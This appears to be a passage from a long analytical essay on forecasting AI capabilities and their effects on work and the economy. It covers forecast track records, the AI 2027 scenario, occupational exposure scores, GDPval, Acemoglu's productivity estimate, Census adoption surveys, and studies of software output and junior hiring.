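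In 2025 a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. If the Riemann proof counts, a forecaster who said 81% gets a Brier score of $(0.81 - 1)^2 = 0.036$, and one who said 30% gets $(0.30 - 1)^2 = 0.49$, where lower is better. If they also forecast another event at 70% and 20% respectively, and it doesn't happen, they score 0.49 and 0.04 on it. Their averages are then almost equal, at 0.263 and 0.265, despite the first forecaster's much better score on the Millennium Prize question.

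Telling forecasters apart takes many questions, especially about rare events. If the true chance of each event is $q$ and one forecaster always says $q$ while another is off by $d$, the gap between their average scores equals two standard errors after about

$$n = \frac{16\,q(1-q)}{d^2}$$

independent questions. Someone who says 80% when the truth is 40% stands out after 24 questions. Someone who says 2% when the truth is 1% has also doubled the probability, but it takes nearly 1,600 questions to show it. Nobody can collect 1,600 independent questions about AI catastrophes, so a good record on benchmark forecasts is at best indirect evidence that someone's 1% or 2% is right.

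Long-range forecasts are also hard to review fairly, because a forecast that something will happen by 2040 can be proven right before then but can't be proven wrong until 2040. In a 2026 review, the only settled forecasts will be those where the event came early, so people will always seem to have underestimated AI, even if they didn't. Forecasts with a fixed date that has already passed give a fairer test.

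### The record so far

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. They expected 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025, which was fast progress by the standards of the time. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, close to what they had predicted for 2025.

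More recent forecasts have missed in both directions:

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 40% by end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 (most LEAP forecasters) | 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (AI 2027) | 85% | 74.5% |
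| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (survey median) | 88% | 81% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 (AI 2027) | $18 billion | About $20 billion |

Todd's forecast of 23% for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, was well above the average forecasts of the experts, the superforecasters and the public, so the typical expert did even worse. He predicted 6 hours for METR's 80% time horizon, which seemed on track in October. He scored his own forecasts, but he included the bad ones, such as the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a problem like a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

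*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known detailed forecast, describes month by month how AI might automate its own research and reach superintelligence during 2027. The group later added a note that 2027 was its single most likely year and that its medians were somewhat later. Press coverage often missed this distinction. When the group lengthened its timelines in December 2025, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the forecast for superintelligence had slipped to 2034.

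Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared their scenario with events. For each quantitative prediction, they divided the actual pace of progress by the predicted pace. The aggregate was about 65% in February 2026 and about 75% in a preliminary July update. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories of prediction had already given 75% in February. The grade also depended on an error in the original report, which had drawn the time-horizon curve incorrectly. Time horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their April 2025 model.

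The weakest prediction was about how much AI speeds up AI research. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, points out that the graders estimated this speed-up at only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the forecasters replied that revenue, then at 80% of the predicted level, had since overtaken the scenario. In November, based on METR's report, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large change within a year suggests that either the speed-up rose very suddenly or at least one of the estimates was poor. Poor estimates are probably part of the explanation, since nobody had measured the speed-up well in 2025.

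Forecasters have erred consistently in one direction only on some kinds of question. They underestimated progress in mathematics, on benchmarks where scores were still low, and recently in revenue. They overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, where the test's flawed tasks may explain part of the miss. Most rightly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Todd finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months took six to eighteen. The deadline for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is now close, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the prediction about a 6% chance.

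The misses are also less independent than they look in a table. Most of the forecasts from 2025 went wrong because the faster pace of progress continued, so misses on five benchmarks are closer to one piece of evidence about forecasters than to five.

### The case against long extrapolation

In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology. He later applied it to thought itself and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) present Adams as a forerunner of today's predictions of a technological singularity. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for instance, accepts that every technology eventually levels off, but argues that a new one always takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential.

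Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mostly about such views of history and only partly about the technology, so AI researchers have no special authority on it. They distinguish "strong" transformationalists, who consider the change inevitable, from "weak" ones, who consider it likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is possible. They also warn that believing the change is inevitable makes it more likely, because companies and governments then race to be first.

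The mathematics gives their doubts some support. Suppose that a capability $y$ follows an S-curve with ceiling $K$, and grows at rate $r$ when it is far below the ceiling. Its growth rate at any moment is

$$\frac{d \ln y}{dt} = r\left(1 - \frac{y}{K}\right)$$

When $y$ has reached a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 10%, and METR's doubling times are too uncertain to reveal a slowdown that small. But about three more doublings would bring $y$ to the ceiling, and at the recent pace an exponential forecast would reach it within a year. Past data alone therefore can't rule out a plateau much more than a year ahead. Forecasters who look further need some other reason to think the ceiling is far away.

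The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* gives a range of plausible outcomes instead of a date: by 2030, progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. This range reflects the uncertainty, but it is too wide to help someone choose between two policies when one is needed only if progress accelerates.

Naam extends his comparison with real research work to AI 2027 and finds that the original scenario overestimates the length of tasks AI can do by more than 100 times. He concedes that this gap is only about seven doublings under exponential growth, so the dispute again depends on how fast real-world task horizons are growing.

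Others doubt the evidence behind the November updates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says METR's heavily redacted report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, although among the most alarmed, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

### How the forecasters reply

The AI Futures forecasters give probabilities and state their conditions, which makes them weak transformationalists in Fisher and Severini's terms. The criticism that they treat the outcome as inevitable therefore mostly doesn't apply to them. They also point out that they have moved their dates both earlier and later. These changes show that they respond to evidence, but shifts of several years within twelve months also show how uncertain each date is.

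Todd answers the objection about ceilings by saying that the expected slowdown has not come. In March 2025 he argued that four drivers of progress would all continue through 2028: larger initial training, reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, and better software around the models. So far they have. This is a reason to expect the trend to continue into 2027, but a much weaker reason to expect it to continue for a decade, since Adams's coal statistics also followed their trend for years.

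Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a far smaller gap between benchmarks and real work than Naam does. It puts horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and finds no sign that the gap is growing rapidly. It uses 50% success where Naam uses 80%, which probably explains some of the difference, since OpenAI's agents improved much more at the 50% level. The post also reports that an earlier estimate of horizons on easy-to-check software tasks was too low. They were expected to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, but seem to be about 20 times as long.

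Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November updates but thinks some people are overreacting. He asks why it took a METR report to make them believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration greatly change the arrival date, so a plan that only works if superintelligence arrives in 2027 is as bad as one that only works if it doesn't.

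People can score the forecast for 2027 soon, which is an advantage, but it lacks resolution criteria. An AI counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher if a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than the AI, and no company is likely to face that choice in public.

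## Predicting effects on work and society from capabilities

Even a correct forecast of when AI will be able to do a piece of work doesn't show how many people will still do it afterwards. To predict a capability's effect, an analyst has to estimate which tasks it applies to, how many organisations adopt it, how their staff change what they do, and the combined effect of these changes.

Suppose AI can speed up tasks that fill 40% of insurance claims handlers' working time. Insurers that employ half of the handlers buy it, their staff use it for 60% of the tasks it suits, and it halves the time a task takes when they do. The total saving is $0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.5$, or 6% of all handlers' working time, far less than the 40% that AI could speed up.

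The effect on jobs then depends on the customers. If AI saves a share $s$ of working time and prices fall by the same share, total working time changes by a factor of

$$(1-s)^{1-\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. People don't crash their cars more often because claims have become cheaper to process, so $\varepsilon$ is near 0 and handlers' hours fall by 6%. Cheaper translation might attract many new customers. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the same 6% saving would raise translators' hours by 6%.

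Adoption can also fail for reasons that benchmarks don't measure. According to Mishra and colleagues, Mohsen Bayati said at the 2019 Stanford workshop that many biomedical computing methods had not spread through healthcare despite promising publications, largely because good scores did not translate into good performance under real-world constraints.

### From benchmarks to occupations

Most predictions about work begin with exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Some researchers use the word more loosely, for a score that only ranks occupations. Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021) used benchmarks to build such a ranking in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*.

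Benchmarks and job descriptions are hard to match directly. Nobody's job requires beating a Go champion, but a program that plays Go well needs memory and planning, which many jobs require. The team therefore put cognitive abilities between the two:

1. They combined two worker surveys with O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, to estimate how much each of 59 tasks matters in 119 occupations.
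2. Six annotators marked which of 14 abilities each task strictly requires, and an ability counted if at least two of them chose it. Writing letters requires comprehension and communication, for example, while standing requires none of the 14.
3. The team added up the abilities for each occupation and rescaled them so that every occupation's weights total 1.
4. AI specialists marked which abilities each of 328 benchmarks requires. The team measured research activity on a benchmark by how often it came up in an archive of documents about AI.

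The exposure score of occupation $o$ is then

$$E_o = \sum_{j=1}^{14} w_{oj}\,a_j$$

where $w_{oj}$ is the weight of ability $j$ in the occupation and $a_j$ is the research activity on that ability. Suppose that research activity is 0.30 for visual processing and 0.05 for physical interaction. A content moderator whose work is 80% visual and 20% physical scores 0.25. A surgeon who needs both equally scores 0.175, because progress in vision alone is less help to someone who also has to operate.

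Tolan and colleagues scored doctors, teachers and engineers as more exposed to AI than cleaners, waiters and shop assistants, and exposure rose with wages. They stress that the score does not measure automation, and they expect AI to assist these workers more often than it replaces them.

They counted documents because gains on different benchmarks are not comparable, and they acknowledge that breakthroughs do not always come where researchers put in the most effort. For example, in their data the share of activity on visual processing rose between 2008 and 2018, while the shares on comprehension and quantitative reasoning fell. Language models then improved greatly at comprehension and quantitative reasoning. Those two abilities were still among the most studied in 2018, which is probably why the ranking does not look badly out of date.

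### Rating tasks directly

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, left out the abilities and judged each task themselves. Their team, mostly from OpenAI, used human raters and GPT-4 to sort O\*NET's 19,265 tasks into three groups:

- **E0**, no exposure: a language model would not halve the time the task takes at equal quality.
- **E1**, direct exposure: a language model alone, used through a chat window, could at least halve the time.
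- **E2**, exposure with software: it could do so only with additional software built around the model.

An occupation's exposure depends on how the analyst counts E2 tasks. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, two of them E1 and four E2, its exposure is 20% when only E1 tasks count, 40% when each E2 task counts as half, and 60% when E2 tasks count in full.

The best-known results give E2 half weight. By that measure, 80% of American workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. On the human ratings, the second share is 3% with E1 alone and 49% with E2 counted in full, so most of the exposure came from software that people had yet to build.

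The human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was directly exposed for 80.8% of tasks, but chance explains most of that agreement. Each rated about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters who each picked 15% at random would agree on about 75% of tasks. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is only about 0.2. Their ratings matched better when E2 tasks also counted as exposed, and better still when averaged by occupation, because errors on single tasks partly cancel out.

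The 50% threshold also discards information. A tool that cut the time for every task by 45% would leave exposure at zero, although a worker using it could produce about 80% more.

### What exposure leaves out

Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when anyone would adopt the technology, and their measure does not separate tasks where AI helps a worker from tasks where it replaces one. Readers have often dropped these caveats. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, found that policy studies still rely on the 2023 scores, while newer research meant to fix their weaknesses circulates mostly among researchers.

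By one estimate, the best models have improved by 26% on the Epoch Capabilities Index since GPT-4. The improvement is real, but the percentage means little because the index's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 100 points to every model's score would cut the 26% by almost half.

Updating the ratings doesn't give a stable answer either. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Yin and others that used three newer models to apply the 2023 rubric. The average exposure ratings differed 3.6-fold between models. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work, which a list of separate tasks describes poorly. The original raters knew language models well but were not experts in the occupations. Eloundou and colleagues themselves found it curious that barbers were rated as fairly exposed.

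Ratings of how exposed an occupation's tasks are to AI only partly predict how much that occupation uses it. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) compares one set of these ratings with an index of how people use Anthropic's Claude. The correlation is 0.60 across all occupations and 0.48 among cognitive ones, the group that interests forecasters most. Squared, these correlations mean that the ratings account for about a third of the variation in use across all occupations and less than a quarter among cognitive ones. Some of the mismatch between ratings and use may be due to the index, which covers only one company's customers.

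The paper also separates executing a task, such as drafting a contract, from evaluating the result, such as checking the draft. AI that drafts ten times as fast can increase the amount of checking needed, so an exposed occupation may employ just as many people, doing a different mix of work.

Frank and colleagues, as summarised by Lund and colleagues, compared a decade of exposure scores and found that they correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with one another. No single score predicted unemployment risk well, but five combined explained about 30% of its variation between occupations. The result of a study that relies on one popular score may therefore depend largely on which score was chosen.

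### Tests built from paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tests AI directly on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work products, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. The average task would take an expert about seven hours.

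On a public subset of 220 tasks, other professionals from the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first round, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Because ties count in the model's favour, parity is slightly above 50%. If graders call 10% of comparisons a tie, two equally good workers would each win or tie 55% of the time. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and the stronger models of 2026 have probably done better.

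Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report very different results in *Remote Labor Index*. They work mostly at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also created Humanity's Last Exam. Their benchmark gives AI agents real remote-work projects of the kind that clients buy from freelancers. In the first tests, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably.

The two benchmarks came out within weeks of each other, so improvements in models cannot explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from how the tasks were written. GDPval's instructions contain everything the model needs, and its tasks leave out work that depends on colleagues, private software or unwritten knowledge. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context.

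The scoring also differs, because a GDPval grader only has to prefer one piece of work to another, and may prefer a flawed one, while a client needs a finished product. Suppose a project has 20 parts and an agent has an independent 83% chance of getting each one right. It would get the whole project right only $0.83^{20}$, or 2.4%, of the time. At 95% per part, it would do so 36% of the time. Scores on whole projects can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

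AI failures matter less when a person checks the work. Suppose an expert needs seven hours to do a task alone, or one hour to check the AI's attempt and seven more to do the task if the attempt isn't good enough. With a success rate $p$, the expected time is $1 + 7(1-p)$ hours. At a success rate of 47.6%, the task takes 4.7 hours on average, a saving of a third. Below about 14%, checking takes more time than the AI saves, so on these assumptions a modest rise in capability can make a useless tool worth using.

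### From tasks to the whole economy

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, turned task-level savings into an estimate for the entire economy. He relied on a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that the gain in total productivity from many small improvements is the share of the economy they affect times the average cost saving:

$$\Delta \ln A = s \times c = 0.046 \times 0.144 = 0.0066$$

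Here $A$ is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. The gain is 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

To get the 4.6%, Acemoglu took about 20% of tasks, weighted by economic value, as exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within the decade. To get the 14.4%, he multiplied an average labour-cost saving of about 27%, drawn from experiments, by labour's share of total costs, a little over half. He thinks even 0.66% may be too high because the experiments covered easy-to-learn tasks, and he puts the gain below 0.53% once harder tasks are included.

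| Assumption | Share of tasks | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Twice as many tasks | 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| Twice the saving | 4.6% | 28.8% | 1.3% |
| Firms automate all the exposed tasks | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Exposure with software, half the labour time saved | 47% | 26.7% | 12.5% |

The bottom row uses the lower figure that Eloundou and colleagues give for tasks exposed with additional software. It assumes universal adoption of AI and tasks of average value, so it is close to an upper limit for the technology of 2023. The theorem is also less accurate for changes that large. Even so, the formula gives results that span a nineteenfold range, depending mostly on the estimates of adoption and savings, and Acemoglu's estimates come from early models.

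The Effective Altruism Forum post *contra acemoglu on ai* objects that Acemoglu leaves out the most important channels, above all AI's use in research and development. It argues that productivity growth could double if more fields could make advances with computing-heavy methods. If AI raised annual productivity growth from 1% to 2%, productivity would be about 10% higher after ten years than without AI, or 16 times the gain Acemoglu predicts. After thirty years it would be 34% higher.

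The main disagreement is whether AI speeds up the discovery of new technologies. In Acemoglu's calculation, AI makes existing tasks cheaper and the gain is complete once firms have adopted it, whereas in the post's scenario the gain grows every year. Acemoglu's ten-year horizon partly justifies his approach, because a new drug or material takes years to get from the laboratory into the economy. That justification weakens over longer horizons, so his figure can't support the general verdict on AI for which it is often cited.

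Evidence that AI speeds up AI research doesn't establish that AI will double productivity growth elsewhere. Anthropic's software improvements took months to reach its products. A better crop takes multiple growing seasons to develop, and a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would add nothing measurable to economic output.

Predictions that AI will far more than double output need a further assumption about which work AI can do. If AI does a share $s$ of all work for free and people still have to do the rest at the old speed, output can rise by a factor of at most $1/(1-s)$. The limit is about 1.9 for 47% of work and 100 for 99%. Explosive growth therefore requires AI to do nearly all work, including physical work, or to find ways around the remaining bottlenecks.

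### Asking a panel

Forecasters can also ask a panel of economists for a growth rate, but the rate alone doesn't show the assumptions behind it. Suppose Economist A sees a 10% chance of very rapid AI progress, and expects growth of 6% a year if it happens and 2% otherwise. Economist B sees an 80% chance, but expects growth of only 2.5% in that case and 2% otherwise. Both forecast 2.4%. If rapid progress arrives, A should raise the forecast to 6%, while B should raise it only to 2.5%. A good survey therefore asks for the probability of each scenario and the growth expected under it, and defines "rapid" by criteria that others can check.

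The quantity being forecast also has to be observable. Official statistics can settle a forecast of "annual growth in real GDP from 2028 to 2032", but a forecast of "growth caused by AI" also needs a disputed estimate of what growth would have been without AI. If the effect is as small as Acemoglu estimates, nobody will be able to see it in the national totals, because US productivity growth often changes by more than a percentage point from one year to the next.

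### Chains of steps towards a harm

GDP shares are a poor measure of some of the effects that worry people most. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that nuclear weapons transformed warfare and international relations but, unlike electricity, did not become widely useful in the economy. They regard a change as transformative when it is practically irreversible, meaning that even a motivated group with the knowledge and resources could not undo it. Few such changes have happened, so there is no trend to extend. Analysts instead break a possible harm into the steps that lead to it and estimate AI's effect on each one.

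The invented example below concerns criminals who want to shut down a city's water supply:

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 40 |
| Attackers get into the office network | 20% | 40% |
| They reach the control system | 10% | 20% |
| They stay unnoticed long enough to do damage | 25% | 30% |
| Manual backup fails | 20% | 20% |
| **Expected shutdowns per year** | **0.02** | **0.19** |

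AI doubles three of the numbers, raises one slightly and doesn't change the one for the backup, so the expected number of shutdowns rises almost tenfold, from one every 50 years to about one every five. Someone who tested only whether AI finds flaws in office networks would have reported a doubling. The opposite mistake is to treat progress on one step as if it were the whole harm, for example by equating chatbots' fluency with voter manipulation.

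The result also depends on the defenders. If the water company uses AI to spot intruders and the attackers' chance of going unnoticed falls to 10% instead of rising to 30%, the expected number is 0.06 a year.

Each of these numbers is a guess, and multiplying them multiplies the errors. Suppose that every number in the right-hand column could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel out, and the product is uncertain by a factor of

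$$2^{\sqrt{5}} \approx 4.7$$

which gives a range from about 0.04 to 0.9 shutdowns a year. If all the errors go the same way, for instance because the analyst has misjudged AI in general, the factor is $2^5 = 32$, and the range runs from one shutdown in 170 years to six every year. Two careful analysts could easily end up at opposite ends without disagreeing by more than fourfold on any step.

Errors on the high side also raise the average more than errors on the low side reduce it. If the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the average number of shutdowns is about 0.26 a year, above the central estimate of 0.19. A city that has to budget for losses should use the average.

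Multiplying average probabilities can also understate the risk, because attackers differ in skill. Suppose that 10% of them are skilled and pass each of two steps 90% of the time, while the rest pass each step 10% of the time. Then 9% of attackers pass both steps, because half of those who pass the first step are skilled, and skilled attackers usually pass the second step too. The average chance of passing each step is 18%, and multiplying the averages gives only about 3%. AI could raise the risk by turning some unskilled attackers into skilled ones.

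If an AI agent makes a dangerous mistake, a monitoring system may catch it before it causes an accident, and a person may catch what the monitor misses. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots, which would make it more likely to miss the agent's mistakes.

Experiments can replace some of the guesses. For example, a trial might measure how much AI helps people get into a test network. But even if it determined that number exactly, the uncertainty in the final figure would shrink only from a factor of 4.7 to a factor of 4, because the other four numbers would be as uncertain as before.

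## Observing the effects and checking the predictions

Researchers now have data on AI adoption and on how output and hiring have changed since. Surveys and company records can show what changed but rarely why, because interest rates, remote work and much else changed in the same years. Experiments can isolate AI's effect, but only for the people, tasks and models tested.

### Who uses AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In late 2023, 3.8% of firms used AI to produce goods and services (US Census Bureau, *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services*, 2023). Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reports that this share rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. Goldschlag points out that the question did not count firms that used AI only for customer service.

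In November 2025 the Census Bureau started asking firms whether they used AI "in any business function". Its interviewers had found that some firms answered no even though they used AI for hiring, accounting or project management, according to the software company Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. From December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% of firms said they used AI (Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026)).

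A chart that joins the two series jumps from 10% to about 17% in three months. At its earlier pace, the old series would have gained less than one point in that time, so the new wording probably accounts for about six of the seven points. There is no single right way to correct the older figures. Adding six points to each makes the 2024 starting value about 11%, which means adoption grew by about 60% before the wording changed. Multiplying each by the ratio of the new series to the old makes the starting value about 7%, which means adoption more than doubled. The Census Bureau could have linked the series by putting both questions to similar firms for a few months, much as analysts link two benchmarks through models tested on both. A Census economist told Ramp that they had opposed the change because it ended the record of growth since 2023.

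Surveys of workers find much higher AI use than surveys of firms, close to 50% (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). One reason is that most firms are small, and large ones use AI more. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% reported using it. In an economy with 900 firms of 5 employees each and 100 firms of 500, if 16% of the small firms and 37% of the large ones used AI, 18% of firms would use it, but those firms would employ 35% of workers. Some people also use AI at work without their employer's knowledge.

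The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, so their expectations can soon be checked against actual use. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms expected to use AI, and by the end of June actual use was in line with that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). More than 20% expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, and actual use up to early May was at or just below that level.

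AI companies can observe use directly. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to tasks in the US government's occupational database, and Claude labels each conversation as automating a task or helping a person with it. These records are good evidence of what people ask for, but not of whether they used the results or saved time. The index reports shares of one company's traffic, so an occupation's share can fall while its use of AI grows. Early editions covered only the consumer app, and later ones added software that calls the model directly, so differences between editions can reflect changes in what Anthropic counted as well as changes in people's habits.

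### More code, fewer releases

Software is a good place to look for effects on output because every change leaves a dated record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

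Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Early adopters of AI had already been far more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have overstated the tools' effect. He et al. instead compared each developer with their own earlier output, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase.

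That estimate could be too high or too low. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average effect at about 14% and 18%, and neither is clearly different from zero. But these methods, and to some extent the preferred one, may understate the gain because they count any improvement that reached everyone at once, including a better model, as part of the general trend over time. Developers produced about 12% more when they started using AI, and most of the rest of the gain came as they used it more.

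Engineers don't seem to have inflated the count of pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests as before. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, though that measure misses faults that nobody has noticed yet. The gain was 44% in newer code and 12%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in code from before 2022. He and colleagues regard the company as an upper bound because it set no limits on spending for AI tools.

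Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined whether more code led to more released and used software, with records on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched AI users with similar developers. Commits, which are saved code changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers added interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the paper, the same developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

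They explain the drop by bottlenecks in the work that people still do. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A rough calculation shows how strong the effect can be. If coding makes up a share $s$ of the work behind a release and AI makes coding instantaneous, then with an elasticity $\sigma$ below 1, releases can rise by a factor of at most

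$$(1-s)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$, the limit is 1.35 if $s = 0.2$, which would fit the observed 30%, and 2.5 if $s = 0.5$. A forecaster who knew only that AI had sped up coding could not have determined which case applied.

The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker guide to output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions by American developers on GitHub, but that this has raised online code contributions by only 3.6%.

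### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on employment comes from Brynjolfsson and his co-authors at Stanford, who use data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026. They divide occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, using the GPT-4 ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth. They see no sign of widespread job losses.

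People aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. The shortfall in exposed jobs is therefore

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} = 0.19$$

or 19%, up from 15% a year earlier. It is a gap between two groups of jobs, and total employment at this age fell by only 2%. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Departures from those jobs actually fell.

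Two comparison groups support the link to AI. The number of young workers in less exposed jobs grew despite the same general slowdown in hiring. Older workers in the exposed jobs faced the same conditions in their occupations and had no comparable shortfall. But neither comparison rules out a cause that specifically affects young people in office jobs. For example, the pandemic may have left graduates less prepared, or firms may find juniors harder to train remotely.

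Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations. In a separate regression, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for sensitivity to interest rates did not change this gap, and controlling for remote work reduced it to between 15 and 17 points. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced it to 9 points. This might mean graduate jobs declined for reasons other than AI. But if AI replaces what people learn at university, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

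Their sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the government's large American Community Survey, with an interval that included zero. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differed mostly in education, health and public administration. The 19% figure is therefore better evidence about office jobs at larger firms than about the whole economy.

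### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When they tested AI exposure alone, a two-standard-deviation increase predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. Suitability for remote work, tested alone, predicted a similar fall. When they tested the two together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that remote work makes juniors less attractive to hire because they are harder to supervise and learn more slowly.

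AI exposure and remote work are hard to separate as explanations because they involve mostly the same occupations. Across occupations, the rankings for the two correlate at 0.77. The occupations that help separate them are those that rank high on one and lower on the other. Bank tellers and receptionists are fairly exposed to AI but can't easily work from home, whereas therapists and lawyers can work remotely but are less exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in more exposed jobs fared worse both in occupations that can be done remotely and in those that can't easily be. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring.

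The disagreement may therefore come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online résumés and judged seniority by role, while the Stanford team used payrolls and age. Noise in the exposure ratings could also matter, because a regression tends to attribute an effect to whichever of two related causes is measured better. Lambert and Schindler simulated this and concluded that the AI ratings would have to be implausibly noisy to produce their result. This supports their finding but doesn't settle the question, since such ratings only moderately predict which occupations actually use Claude.

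The timing of the decline in junior hiring gives some support to both remote work and AI as explanations. The Harvard economist David Deming notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. AI can't have started that decline, though it could have prolonged it. The Stanford team found that AI-exposed jobs had boomed during the pandemic and were back at roughly their 2018–2019 position by November 2022. They have since fallen about 17 points below it, and were still falling in mid-2026. Remote work spread mainly in 2020 and 2021, so a gap that is still widening five years later fits AI better, unless firms were very slow to change whom they hire.

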